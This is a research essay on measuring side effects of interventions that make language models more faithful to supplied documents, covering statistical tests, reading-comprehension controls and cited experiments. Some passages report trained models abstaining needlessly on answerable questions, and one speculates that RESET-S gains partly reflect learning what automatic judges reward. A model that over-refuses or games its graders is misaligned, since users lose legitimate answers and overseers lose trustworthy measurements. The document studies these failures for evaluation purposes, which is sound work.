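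Probability scoring can also hide damage. A steering vector that is too strong might make the model repeat one phrase endlessly, even though B remains the most probable letter at the first step. Context-aware decoding poses a simpler problem. It changes how the model's scores are combined, so a tester who reads the ordinary probabilities bypasses the intervention and will always find no change. The tester has to apply the decoding formula when scoring the options too.

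Scoring methods have given different results in research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous or private information. Researchers often check whether the information is gone by fine-tuning the model a little more and seeing whether it comes back. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that this fine-tuning restored accuracy to the original model's level when answers were scored by letter probability, but not when they were scored by the probability of the answer's text. A tester using only one of these methods could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

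Goyal and Daumé had a related problem with answer formats. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, scored zero on school mathematics before any steering, mainly because it didn't follow the formatting instructions, though it often had the right answer. A score of zero can't fall, so the test was useless as a control until they graded the replies more leniently. The steered and unsteered models then did about equally well.

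It makes sense to report both scores and the share of replies that contain no letter. If only the generated score falls, the cause may be a change in how the model writes, and reading a few dozen of the failed replies will usually show whether it is.

### RACE, a larger alternative

RACE is a much larger multiple-choice reading test than MCTest, taken from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. It has 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, each with four options, as in MCTest. Its high-school test set alone has 3,498 questions, nearly six times as many as the MC500 test set. The passages are harder and more varied, and include news, advertisements, biographies and philosophy.

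That variety is also a disadvantage, because a model may already know the facts in a news report or a biography. *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a review of reading tests, points out that many MCTest answers can be found only in the story. Its main criticism is that MCTest is too small to train a good model, which doesn't matter for a control.

RACE's questions also have many faults, even though teachers wrote them. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) examined the high-school test set by hand in *EMBRACE*. They excluded questions about vocabulary or text layout, along with a few passages that were lists or tables, and judged the remaining 3,424 questions. Only 200, about 6%, had no problem in the passage, the question or the options. The errors they list include ambiguous questions, overlapping options and questions that a student can answer without reading the passage.

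The 6% figure makes RACE sound worse than it is because the audit counts grammatical mistakes as severe, and most models can understand the text despite them. In 2,160 cases, the only faults were in the passage. Another 83 questions had clean passages but severe faults in the question or options. One person did most of the judging, though all three researchers discussed difficult cases.

Some bad questions do little harm in a comparison of one model before and after an intervention. If the answer key is wrong, a model that reads correctly loses the point both times. Ambiguous questions cause more trouble, because a model that scores two defensible options about equally may switch between them for a trivial reason, and each switch adds noise.

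Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, report RACE scores beside a faithfulness score, so their study is one of the closest available to the design discussed here. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,600 questions from eight reading sets. They rewarded one version for correct answers, and another also for answers that the model itself judged the document to support, whether or not those answers seemed true. They tested faithfulness with the FaithEval set whose documents argue for wrong answers to science questions.

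| Training | FaithEval | RACE | DROP | Average of the eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 41.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 61.8% | 86.2% | 50.7% | 62.1% |
| Rewards for correct and supported answers | 70.4% | 84.5% | 24.2% | 57.0% |

The extra reward raised the faithfulness score by 8.6 points and lowered the RACE score by only 1.7. But it cut the score on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic over a passage, by more than half. Someone who had used RACE as the only control would have thought the model became more faithful with almost no loss in reading comprehension.

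Rentschler and Roberts did not use RACE as a control, and it would not have been a clean one because they included it in the training mix. They also tested only 100 held-out questions from each set, so a fall of 1.7 points represents about two questions. They scored by exact match, so part of the large gain from the first round of training, and possibly part of the loss on DROP, may reflect the format of the answers.

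### Telling a real drop from chance

Even 600 questions are only a sample of the questions someone could ask about children's stories. If a model gets 95% of them right, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is:

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 600) = 0.0089, or 0.9 percentage points

For the 240 test questions of MC160 it would be 1.4 points.

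Suppose the score falls from 95% to 93% after an intervention. If the tester treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. That is weak evidence of damage. But the model answered the same 600 questions both times, and the tester can use that fact by counting the individual changes:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
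|---|---|---|
| Right before | 550 | 20 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 22 |

The 572 questions with the same result both times provide no evidence about the direction of change. Of the 28 that changed, the model lost 20 and gained 8. If the intervention had no effect on reading, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test asks how often 28 tosses would be at least as lopsided as 20 to 8:

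p = 2 × (probability of 8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses) = 0.036

The paired test therefore gives a p of about 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the unpaired test. This advantage depends on how many answers change. With 30 losses and 18 gains, the drop would still be two points, but p would be about 0.11.

Richardson and colleagues asked researchers to share the score their systems gave every option, partly so that others could run paired tests. In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) used McNemar's test to compare their word-matching program with the original one. The new program's 2.7-point lead on MC500 was statistically significant, but its 4.2-point lead on the smaller MC160 was not.

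Some models generate text partly at random, so a few answers will change even without the intervention. Running the unmodified model twice shows how many. If 15 answers change between two identical runs, randomness may account for many of the 28 changes above.

### Four questions, one story

McNemar's test assumes that the changes are independent, but the 600 questions come from only 150 stories. A model that confuses two characters in a story may get all four questions about that story wrong. In an extreme case, the 20 losses could come from five stories and the 8 gains from two. That would leave only seven independent changes, five losses and two gains, and p would be 0.45 instead of 0.04.

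A tester can deal with this by treating each story as a unit. One method adds up the net change for each story, randomly flips the signs of these totals thousands of times, and counts how often the overall change is at least as large as the observed one. This gives the same result as McNemar's test if every changed answer comes from a different story, and a larger, more accurate p-value when the changes cluster within stories.

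The stories are not fully independent either, since one worker could write up to five of the stories in MC500. The data files identify each worker by an anonymous number, so a cautious tester could group the stories by worker.

### "No significant drop" is a weak claim

Papers often report that an intervention caused no significant drop on a control test. That can mean that the ability survived or that the test was too small to detect the loss. If a model loses eight correct answers and gains three on the MC160 test, its score falls by 2.1 points, about as much as in the MC500 example, but p is 0.23. A tester could therefore make a finding of no significant drop more likely by using fewer questions.

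A stronger claim is that any drop is smaller than some stated margin. The tester chooses the margin before running the test, according to how much loss users could tolerate, and then works out the largest drop that is reasonably compatible with the results. If L is the number of losses, G the number of gains and n the number of questions, then approximately:

drop = (L − G) ÷ n

standard error of the drop = √(L + G − (L − G)² ÷ n) ÷ n

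upper limit = drop + 1.645 × standard error

The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit. In the MC160 example, that limit is 2.1 + 1.645 × 1.4 = 4.4 points. The results are compatible with no loss of reading ability, but also with a loss that many users would notice.

If a model loses 12 answers and gains 10 on the MC500 test, its score drops by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.6. The tester can report that any drop is probably below two points. A one-point margin would be much harder to meet, because even with equal losses and gains, no more than 13 answers in total could change. Clustering within stories would lower that number further.

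### Easy questions and familiar stories

The MCTest stories are suitable for seven-year-olds, and current models probably answer almost all the questions correctly. Severe damage to a model's reading ability can lower that score, but mild damage may not. A model could become much worse at following a long contract and still answer questions about these stories correctly.

MC500 contains some harder questions, but too few to affect the total score much. Smith and colleagues counted 29 test questions that involve negation, such as which food a character didn't eat. If an intervention made a model fail three more of these, its accuracy on negation would fall by ten points, but its total score by only half a point. They also found one question that requires working out the probability of an event and another that requires a complicated volume calculation, which few seven-year-olds could do.

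A strong model's few remaining errors may be due more to the questions than to the model, since even the human raters agreed with the answer key only 97% of the time. A tester could separately examine the 328 test questions marked as needing several sentences of the story to answer, or add a harder test.

The stories are also short. Those in MC500 average 212 words, far fewer than the longest documents in FACTS Grounding. An intervention that makes a model use less information from the middle of a long document could therefore leave its MCTest score unchanged.

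Another weakness is that models may have seen the test in training. Richardson and colleagues keep the test answers in a separate file and ask researchers to download it only for a final evaluation. But MCTest has been online since 2013, and other reading tests have reused some of its stories. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows the stories, questions, options and answers side by side.

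Exposure in training would undermine the main reason for using invented stories, because a model that has memorised what James did has the answer in its parametric knowledge. An intervention that made the model rely less on memory might then lower its score without harming its reading. Writing new stories is the surest remedy. Richardson and colleagues spent about $4 on each story, including the checks, and planned to replace the stories regularly. A tester can also change names and details in the old stories, as long as the questions and options change to match.

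### Guessing without the story

Some MCTest questions can be partly answered without reading the story. For example, a question about a turtle named James asks for the turtle's name and offers Fries, Pudding, James and Jane, and anyone could rule out the first two.

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, discuss systems that answer such questions without the passage and do significantly better than chance. To find the guessable questions, they measure how many options a system without the passage is, in effect, choosing between. The number is four if the system gives four options equal probability, two if it splits the probability equally between two of them, and one if it puts all the probability on one. When this number was low, people could often answer the question without the passage too. A second measure is how much the passage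 adds to what the system could work out from the question and options.

The simplest safeguard is to run the 600 questions without the stories, both before and after the intervention. Guessing would give 25%, but suppose the model gets 45% without the stories and 95% with them. An intervention that stopped it from reading altogether would lower its score with the stories to about 45%, so the useful range of the test is 50 points, not 70. A very high score without the stories suggests that the model has memorised the test, especially if its correct answers include specific story details, such as James going home without paying.

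Removing the stories doesn't reveal every shortcut, because a program can use a story without understanding it. Smith and colleagues' system mostly counted how many words an option and its question shared with parts of the story, plus a few rules for things like pronouns and negation. It answered 62.7% of the MC500 test questions correctly, so a model that had lost most of its understanding but could still match words might score around 60%.

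A good score is therefore not proof of comprehension. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) borrows the idea of construct validity from psychology, where researchers must show that a test measures the ability it is named after. Without such evidence, MCTest scores show only that a model can answer questions about short stories.

### The order of the options

A model may favour some option letters over others, and the effect can be large. *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension* (2024) scored the same models on RACE in several ways. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters got 69.8% when scored by letter, but 46.7% when the options were also rotated. Scoring by the text of the options gave between 50% and 65%, depending on the method. These results are too old to show how much current models depend on option order, but they show that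 it needs checking.

An intervention may change which letter the model tends to choose, so keeping the options in the same order before and after it isn't enough. If a steered model chooses A more often, it will lose points where the answer is B, C or D, even if it reads as well as before. The tester can ask each question four times, with the right answer under a different letter each time, and average the results. This produces 2,400 replies, but they still concern only 600 questions and 150 stories, and the statistical analysis must account for this grouping.

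### Forced choice hides abstention

Every MCTest question has a right answer among its options, and none of the options is "the story doesn't say". An ordinary MCTest question therefore can't test whether a model would abstain when the evidence is missing, which Zhang and colleagues count as part of faithfulness.

Probability scoring can even hide that a model has begun to abstain too often. Suppose an intervention makes a model refuse to answer 120 of the 600 questions, although the stories contain the answers. The score may stay at 95%, because probability scoring ignores what the model would have written and picks the most probable letter. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) raises a similar concern in its title, that the chosen letter may only mark the option the model rates as least wrong.

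Generation scoring counts the refusals, but as wrong answers. If the model gets 95% of the 480 questions it answers right, its score is 456 ÷ 600 = 76%. This looks like a severe loss of reading skill, when the model has only become too cautious. Counting refusals separately would distinguish the two.

A tester can add a fifth option, "the story doesn't say", and give the model some stories with the evidence removed. The tester has to check that the remaining text doesn't still suggest the answer. For example, if the tester deletes the sentence in which James leaves without paying, the aunt is still waiting in his room in the next paragraph, and a good reader could guess that he went home. Adding an option also changes the test, so the tester has to run the new version on the unmodified model too, and can't compare the result with published MCTest scores.

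## Collateral damage from making models more faithful

An intervention that makes a model more faithful may also make it worse at something else. The model could become worse at reading, which a test such as MCTest is meant to detect. It could also lose knowledge or fluency, or become worse at ignoring a useless document. Each control covers only some of these problems, so which ones an experimenter finds depends largely on the controls they choose.

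### Three checks

Goyal and Daumé use three checks for side effects. One tests general ability unrelated to documents, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and the fluency of the model's replies to neutral requests.

They also check a behaviour closely related to the one they want to change. For faithfulness, they chose closed-book questions, which the model should still be able to answer from memory.

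Their last check repeats this with a document in the prompt that is on the right subject but doesn't help answer the question, so the model should still answer from memory. In the basketball example, the question is who won in 1994, and the document names only the 1996 winner, the Kentucky Wildcats.

Few researchers had looked for all three kinds of damage. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier works on steering. Eight measured fluency or performance on general benchmarks, two looked at a closely related behaviour (one only in part), and none tested that behaviour under changed conditions.

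### Steering and distracting documents

Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models with two to eight billion parameters. They built each steering vector from 256 questions in NQ-Swap, the collection of documents with swapped names, and tested it on 500 others. They also included questions without documents, paired with the answers the model remembered, to protect its memory.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with two of the methods. Difference-in-means simply subtracts one set of average activations from another. The supervised vector is trained to make the wanted answers as probable as possible.

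| Test | Before steering | Change with difference-in-means | Change with supervised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered document (document's answer) | 0.35 | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | +0.07 | −0.27 |
| School mathematics | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| No document (remembered answer) | 0.49 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Distracting document (remembered answer) | 0.46 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

The harm from difference-in-means steering appears only in the last row. Before steering, a distracting document lowered the model's score by three points compared with having no document (0.49 to 0.46). After steering, the drop was 23 points (0.48 to 0.25).

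Every method had the same effect on every model. Llama-3.1-8B lost about half of its accuracy with distracting documents, and the three smaller models lost 64% to 96% of theirs.

The training examples may explain why. Each had either a document containing the target answer or no document. A vector that made the model take a name from whatever document it received would have fitted these examples perfectly.

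The supervised vector did more obvious harm. It lowered the MMLU score to 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Closed-book accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because the training examples included closed-book questions. Closed-book questions are therefore a poor substitute for a general benchmark, even though both test what a model knows.

MMLU can miss a decline in a model's writing because the model only has to choose an option. The steering method ReFT-r1 raised Qwen-7B's MMLU score by one point, but the perplexity of the model's replies rose from 3.8 to 14.8. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model, so the steered model was probably writing much less fluently.

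### What should a model do with a useless document?

With a distracting document, Goyal and Daumé count a reply as correct only if it matches the remembered answer, "Arkansas". They assume a model should answer from memory when the document doesn't help. This assumption suits a general assistant, but strict faithfulness would require the model to abstain.

The 21-point drop has two possible explanations, because "Kentucky" and "the document does not say" both count as wrong. The steered model may have started taking names from irrelevant documents, or it may have started to abstain. Goyal and Daumé favor the first explanation, which is more likely because the training examples taught the model to give answers and never to abstain. Still, for someone who wants strict faithfulness, any part of the drop that came from abstaining would be an improvement.

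Separate counts of remembered answers, names taken from the distracting document and abstentions would settle the matter.

### A collapse that general benchmarks did not show

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger loss when they used reinforcement learning to train models to answer when the document was sufficient and abstain when it was not. With a sufficient document, the reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining. With an insufficient document, it was +1 for abstaining and −1 for any answer.

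In one version of the experiment, all the sufficient documents were single passages from *SQuAD*, and all the insufficient ones were sets of several Wikipedia passages. Another version used paired data, in which each question came with both a sufficient and an insufficient document. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Before training | Mismatched data | Paired data |
|---|---|---|---|
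| Several passages, sufficient: correct | 73.8% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Several passages, insufficient: abstains | 43.4% | 96.7% | 81.9% |
| One passage, sufficient: correct | 73.4% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| One passage, insufficient: abstains | 54.6% | 16.8% | 86.4% |
| Altered document: gives its answer | 29.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.1% | 35.5% | 36.6% |
| IFEval | 76.9% | 79.5% | 77.8% |
| MATH500 | 33.4% | 36.2% | 38.0% |

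After training on mismatched data, the model correctly answered none of the questions that required several passages. It abstained on 95.6% of them, although the evidence was there, and got the rest wrong. With single passages, however, it answered 83.2% of the questions whose evidence was missing. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question or document and ignore whether the evidence was present.

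The general benchmarks showed almost no damage. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MATH500 consists of mathematics problems. None of them requires the model to answer from retrieved passages, so they could not detect the new habit. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that faithfulness training does not affect general capabilities may be a fair summary of the benchmarks, but the model had become useless for a common kind of document question.

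The altered-document score also gave no sign of a problem, since it rose by 23 points, more than with paired data. An experimenter who measured faithfulness with altered documents and used MMLU-Pro as the control would have reported a clear success.

A short reading test might also have missed the collapse, though this is an inference because Zhang and colleagues did not run MCTest or RACE on these models. An MCTest story is a single short passage, like the *SQuAD* documents on which the model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 91.6%. If the model had learned to abstain when it saw several passages, it would probably have answered questions about a single story as usual. If it had instead learned to abstain when a question required combining facts, the MCTest questions that draw on several sentences might have revealed some of the damage.

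In the opposite mismatch, where the sufficient documents had several passages and the insufficient ones had only one, the same model's accuracy on sufficient single passages fell from 73.4% to 32.3%. That loss would have been easier to catch, because MCTest might well have shown it if the tester scored written replies and did not force the model to choose a letter.

The damage also varied between models. With the mismatched data that ruined Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on sufficient sets of several passages fell from 45.9% to 18.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.2% to 26.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, but rose from 56.8% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B. Training data that did no harm to one model may therefore still harm another.

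### Why paired data avoided the collapse

The rewards explain how the mismatched data went wrong. Suppose a model abstains whenever it sees several passages and never looks for the evidence. In the mismatched data, documents with several passages are always insufficient, so this rule earns +1 every time. In the paired data, the same question also appears with sufficient passages, where abstaining earns −1:

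average reward = (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0

Always answering questions about single passages has the same weakness. With the mismatched data, this rule gets up to +1 each time. With the paired data, it gets at most +1 when the document contains the evidence and always −1 when it doesn't, so its average can't exceed zero. A model can do better only by checking whether the document contains the evidence.

With paired data, all four models became better at answering when given the evidence and abstaining when not. Llama-3.1-8B did both correctly on 61.0% of questions with several passages, up from 30.0%. But it also abstained unnecessarily on 10.6% of these questions, up from 6.5%, and Qwen3-4B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 34.9% to 31.0%.

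The mix of sufficient and insufficient documents in training matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on sufficient documents, both Llama models answered every question whose evidence was missing. Models trained only on insufficient documents abstained so often that the share of pairs with both replies right fell to zero. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval scores were nearly the same, at 78.4% after training on sufficient documents alone and 78.8% on insufficient ones. A general benchmark can therefore fail to distinguish a model that never abstains from one that almost always does.

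A control for abstention therefore needs both documents that contain the answer and documents that don't. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which describes adapting a language model to Greek, reports correct refusals on unanswerable questions separately from needless refusals on answerable ones.

### Relevant, conflicting and irrelevant documents

Distracting documents also cause trouble for other kinds of intervention. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on nine language models, though not every method works with every model. They used relevant documents, irrelevant documents, and conflicting documents, which contradict the model's memory or the correct answer. With relevant and conflicting documents, the model scores a point for giving the document's answer. With irrelevant ones, it scores a point for repeating the answer it gave without a document, even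 if that answer is wrong.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, where the irrelevant documents are other paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page.

| Method | How it works | Relevant | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.2% | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuning | trains on relevant, irrelevant, false and empty documents | 59.6% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
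| Prompting | picks the best of 12 prompts | 75.8% | 66.7% | 29.1% |
| Multi-agent | has the model check relevance, then its own answer | 66.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| PH3, towards the document | disables attention heads linked to memory | 75.3% | 64.4% | 26.9% |
| PH3, towards memory | disables attention heads linked to the document | 76.4% | 66.1% | 30.9% |
| COIECD | contrastive decoding for conflicts | 76.2% | 60.1% | 40.8% |
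| ACD | contrastive decoding for irrelevant documents | 76.3% | 62.1% | 44.6% |

Every method that helped this model ignore irrelevant documents also made it follow fewer conflicting ones. The multi-agent method gained 42 points with irrelevant documents and lost 13 with conflicting ones. This happens partly because models confuse false documents with irrelevant ones. In tests on short invented facts, they often replied that a statement was untrue and that the document was therefore irrelevant.

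Hagström and colleagues conclude that using relevant documents conflicts with ignoring irrelevant ones, and that no method does both well. One exception was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning improved its results with all three kinds of document, raising its score with irrelevant ones from 25.3% to 41.7%. But fine-tuning lowered the relevant-document scores of all three instruction-tuned Qwen models by 10 to 19 points. The conflict may therefore come partly from the models' earlier training as well as from the methods.

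Simple test data can exaggerate both the benefit and the harm. On CounterFact, a set of short factual statements, the version of PH3 that favours documents raised the base Qwen2.5-7B's score with conflicting documents from 36.0% to 96.3%, but cut its score with irrelevant documents from 79.0% to 16.7%. On Natural Questions, the same method lowered the conflicting-document score by two points and left the irrelevant-document score unchanged. The original CounterFact prompt had no instructions or examples, and Hagström and colleagues suggest that some methods may only compensate for a poor prompt.

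Irrelevant documents are also hard to find. On 244 Natural Questions items, or 14% of those labelled irrelevant, at least five of the nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the document. A model loses a point for switching, even though its new answer is right. Some of these documents may have contained the evidence. Others revealed the answer without supporting it, such as one with the heading "Scythe" for a question about the Grim Reaper's weapon.

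DRUID, a fact-checking collection that *CUB* also uses, has the most realistic documents but hardly any irrelevant ones. Only about 17 of its 4,302 test items (0.4%) have an irrelevant document, so one reply changes the score on those items by about six points. The later published version of *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models and again finds that most methods can't handle the full range of documents.

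### Setting the limits in advance

A control is more useful if the experimenter decides beforehand how much damage is acceptable. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with three "gates" that a steering method must pass. Despite its name, the benchmark tests steering of behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, not faithfulness to a document, but faithfulness tests could use similar gates.

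| Gate | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Control | The average probability of the wanted answer is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15. Accuracy has risen by at least five points, and results vary little between questions. |
| Utility | Accuracy on general tests has fallen by no more than two points. |
| Robustness | When the prompt changes, the wanted answer keeps at least 80% of its probability, even in the worst case. |

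The experimenter chooses the steering strength once and uses it for all three gates. Otherwise, they might pass each gate with a different strength, even if no single strength passes all three.

Ding and colleagues published verdicts for two steering methods on four models, with refusal as the target. All eight combinations failed the control gate. On every model, one method passed the utility gate and the other failed it. Only one combination passed the robustness gate, and that pass is misleading. The probability of the wanted answer started at just 0.58 and fell to 0.48 when the question was encoded. The combination passed because 0.48 ÷ 0.58 = 0.83, but each question had two options, so 0.48 is about what guessing would give. A gate based on this ratio favours methods whose effect is small from the start.

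The robustness gate also differs from Goyal and Daumé's check under changed conditions in that it tests whether the intended effect survives when the prompt changes, while they test whether behaviour that should stay the same does. An intervention could keep its effect under every prompt and still make the model easy to distract.

The utility results include some of the best evidence for using a reading test alongside MMLU. On Llama-2-13B, three of the four steering methods lowered RACE scores by 3.0 to 4.1 points and raised MMLU scores by 0.4 to 1.4, averaged over eight steering targets. An experimenter who ran only MMLU would have seen no loss. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, the same three methods lowered both scores, and each lowered RACE more than MMLU.

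Averaging benchmarks can hide such a loss. ITI, one of the three methods, lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's RACE score by 3.0 points, but the average change across RACE, MMLU and two other tests was −1.7 points, within the two-point limit. If reading matters to users, the reading score should have its own limit.

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) include FaithEval's three document tasks among the behaviours to steer, and test ten other behaviours for side effects, including sycophancy, moral judgment and science reasoning. They found that side effects depended on the particular combination of model, method and target. None of the ten is a reading comprehension test, so even this broad set of controls could miss damage to reading.

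### Faithfulness and following instructions

Researchers noticed a conflict between faithfulness and other training goals before most of this work on steering was done. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on document tasks and then on general instructions, or in the reverse order. Their seven-billion-parameter models are now several generations old.

Researchers first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from documents, then trained it on general instructions. The second stage raised its instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered its faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55. Its replies also became longer, which gives a model more chances to make unsupported claims, but faithfulness fell substantially even among short replies.

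Researchers relying on ROUGE-L, a common control, would have had little warning. This score, which measures how much of its wording a reply shares with a reference answer, fell only from 0.34 to 0.32 on the same tasks. A summary can contain more unsupported claims and still resemble the reference about as much as before.

Training in the other order damaged instruction following. Vicuna-7B, a chat version of LLaMA, became much more faithful after training on document tasks, but its instruction-following score fell from 0.79 to 0.49. Some of the drop is probably due to shorter replies, since GPT-4 rated the replies and may have preferred fuller ones. In a separate sample, the score fell by 36.8% overall and still fell by 22.0% among replies that stayed about the same length.

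Mixing the two kinds of training data recovered most of it:

| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness, short extracts | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Both kinds mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

In RESET-S, the mixed model writes many replies to each training prompt. Automatic judges score the replies for faithfulness, instruction following and task performance, and the model then trains on the best ones. This last stage used only 2,000 examples. Some of its gain could come from learning what the judges reward, because Wu and colleagues used similar judges to score the final model. The gain extended to document collections absent from the training data, but the same kind of judges scored those results,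 so the problem isn't ruled out.

Making the model more faithful therefore did not have to cause this damage. Much of it came from training on one kind of task for so long that the model lost its ability to do the other. Similarly, training on Zhang and colleagues' mismatched data led a model to treat two kinds of document differently.

A more recent paper, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), suggests that general training still harms faithfulness in some cases. It tests models on documents that make false or harmful claims, and finds that better models report such documents less faithfully. It traces the effect to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. The result seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that recent models almost always repeat a false sentence. The harmful claims could explain part of the difference, since models learn in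 post-training to avoid repeating harmful material. If so, tests on harmless documents would not reveal this kind of unfaithfulness.

### Which control detects which damage

| Control | Damage it can reveal | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of ordinary replies | Unnatural or garbled writing, as with ReFT-r1 on Qwen-7B | Fluent answers that come from the wrong source |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro or mathematics | Broad loss of knowledge or reasoning, as with the supervised vector | Habits that appear only when the prompt contains documents |
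| Instruction following | Replies that no longer do what the user asked, as with Vicuna-7B | Needless abstention on document questions, as with Zhang and colleagues' mismatched data |
| Closed-book questions | Loss of remembered facts | Distraction by a useless document |
| Questions with an irrelevant document | A tendency to take answers from any document supplied | The difference between distraction and abstention, unless the tester counts them separately |
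| Single-passage reading, such as MCTest or RACE | Loss of ordinary reading skill, as with three steering methods on Llama-2-13B | Damage limited to sets of several passages (an inference) |
| Several passages with the evidence present | Needless abstention and failure to combine facts | Answers given without evidence |
| The same questions with the evidence removed | Answers given without evidence | Needless abstention |

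## Separating reliance on the document from skill at reading it

A faithfulness score reflects both a model's reliance on the document and its skill at reading it, so a large gain in reliance can hide a loss of reading skill.

Let r be reliance, the share of questions on which the model takes its answer from the document. Let u be reading skill, the share of those questions on which it finds the right answer there. Let k be closed-book accuracy, the share of questions it can answer from memory. On altered documents, the two answers should then appear at these rates:

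document's answer = r × u

remembered answer = (1 − r) × k

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) divide the task in the same way. They argue that a model has to find the document's answer, recall its own answer and choose which to give.

### Two interventions with the same score

Suppose that k is 0.8 and that interventions A and B start from the same model. The reading control has four options per question, and the model guesses whenever it fails to find the answer, so the model scores u + (1 − u) ÷ 4.

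| | r | u | Document's answer | Remembered answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio | Reading control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.37 | 92.5% |
| After A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 0.18 | 92.5% |
| After B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 8% | 20% | 0.10 | 85% |

A and B both raise the share of responses that give the document's answer by 18 points, and B has the better memorisation ratio. Someone who had only those two figures would choose B, although B has made the model worse at reading. The control shows this decline, and so does the "neither" column, but few papers publish that column.

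A tester who knows k can even work backwards from the altered documents alone:

r = 1 − remembered answer ÷ k

u = document's answer ÷ r

For B, this gives r = 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 0.9 and u = 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8, which are the correct values. The reading control is still needed, because the calculation assumes that the model tries to answer every question. Suppose intervention A also makes the model abstain on a tenth of the questions. The rate of document answers falls to 64.8% and the rate of remembered answers to 14.4%, and the formulas give r = 0.82 and u = 0.79. The tester would conclude that reading skill had dropped by 11 points, when the model was only abstaining more often.

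Altered documents can cause models to abstain. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) gave models from 2023 short texts that contradicted what the models had learned in training. When the text plainly stated the answer, 93% of the errors were abstentions and 7% were answers from training.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The reading control measures u only if the model relies on the invented stories almost completely. Basmov and colleagues tested this with 50 questions that ChatGPT could answer, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. For each question, they wrote a true one-sentence text, a false one (in this case, that she fought for immigrants' rights), and one about an imaginary subject, "the Zogloxians". They scored each reply out of 100 by how many words it shared with the right answer. All the models did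 almost perfectly on the true texts and the ones about imaginary subjects. On the false texts, GPT-3.5 scored below 70, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts.

Memory therefore interfered with the false texts but hardly with the imaginary ones, which supports using invented stories. But a single sentence is easier to follow than a 200-word story. General knowledge can also suggest an answer to a question about an invented character, such as the wrong option "ate them" in the MCTest question about James the turtle and his fries.

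Reading skill may not carry over from one kind of test to another. Choosing an option is easier than writing an answer, and children's stories are easier to read than contracts. Basmov and colleagues asked models to answer a question and then check whether the text contained evidence for the answer. The models often corrected their first reply after checking, so some could judge whether a text supported an answer better than they could answer from it. More worryingly, the training that Rentschler and Roberts used barely lowered RACE scores but halved the score on questions involving arithmetic.

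The formulas also treat r and u as independent, and the same experiments give reason to doubt that. Basmov and colleagues rewrote their texts as possibilities and conditions. One text stated only that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. The right reply is that the text doesn't say what they fought for, but models often answered "women's rights". Whether the subject was real or imaginary also made the most difference on these harder texts. One model, told that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency now, answered "Euro". Memory affected even models that had seemed unaffected by it on plain statements.

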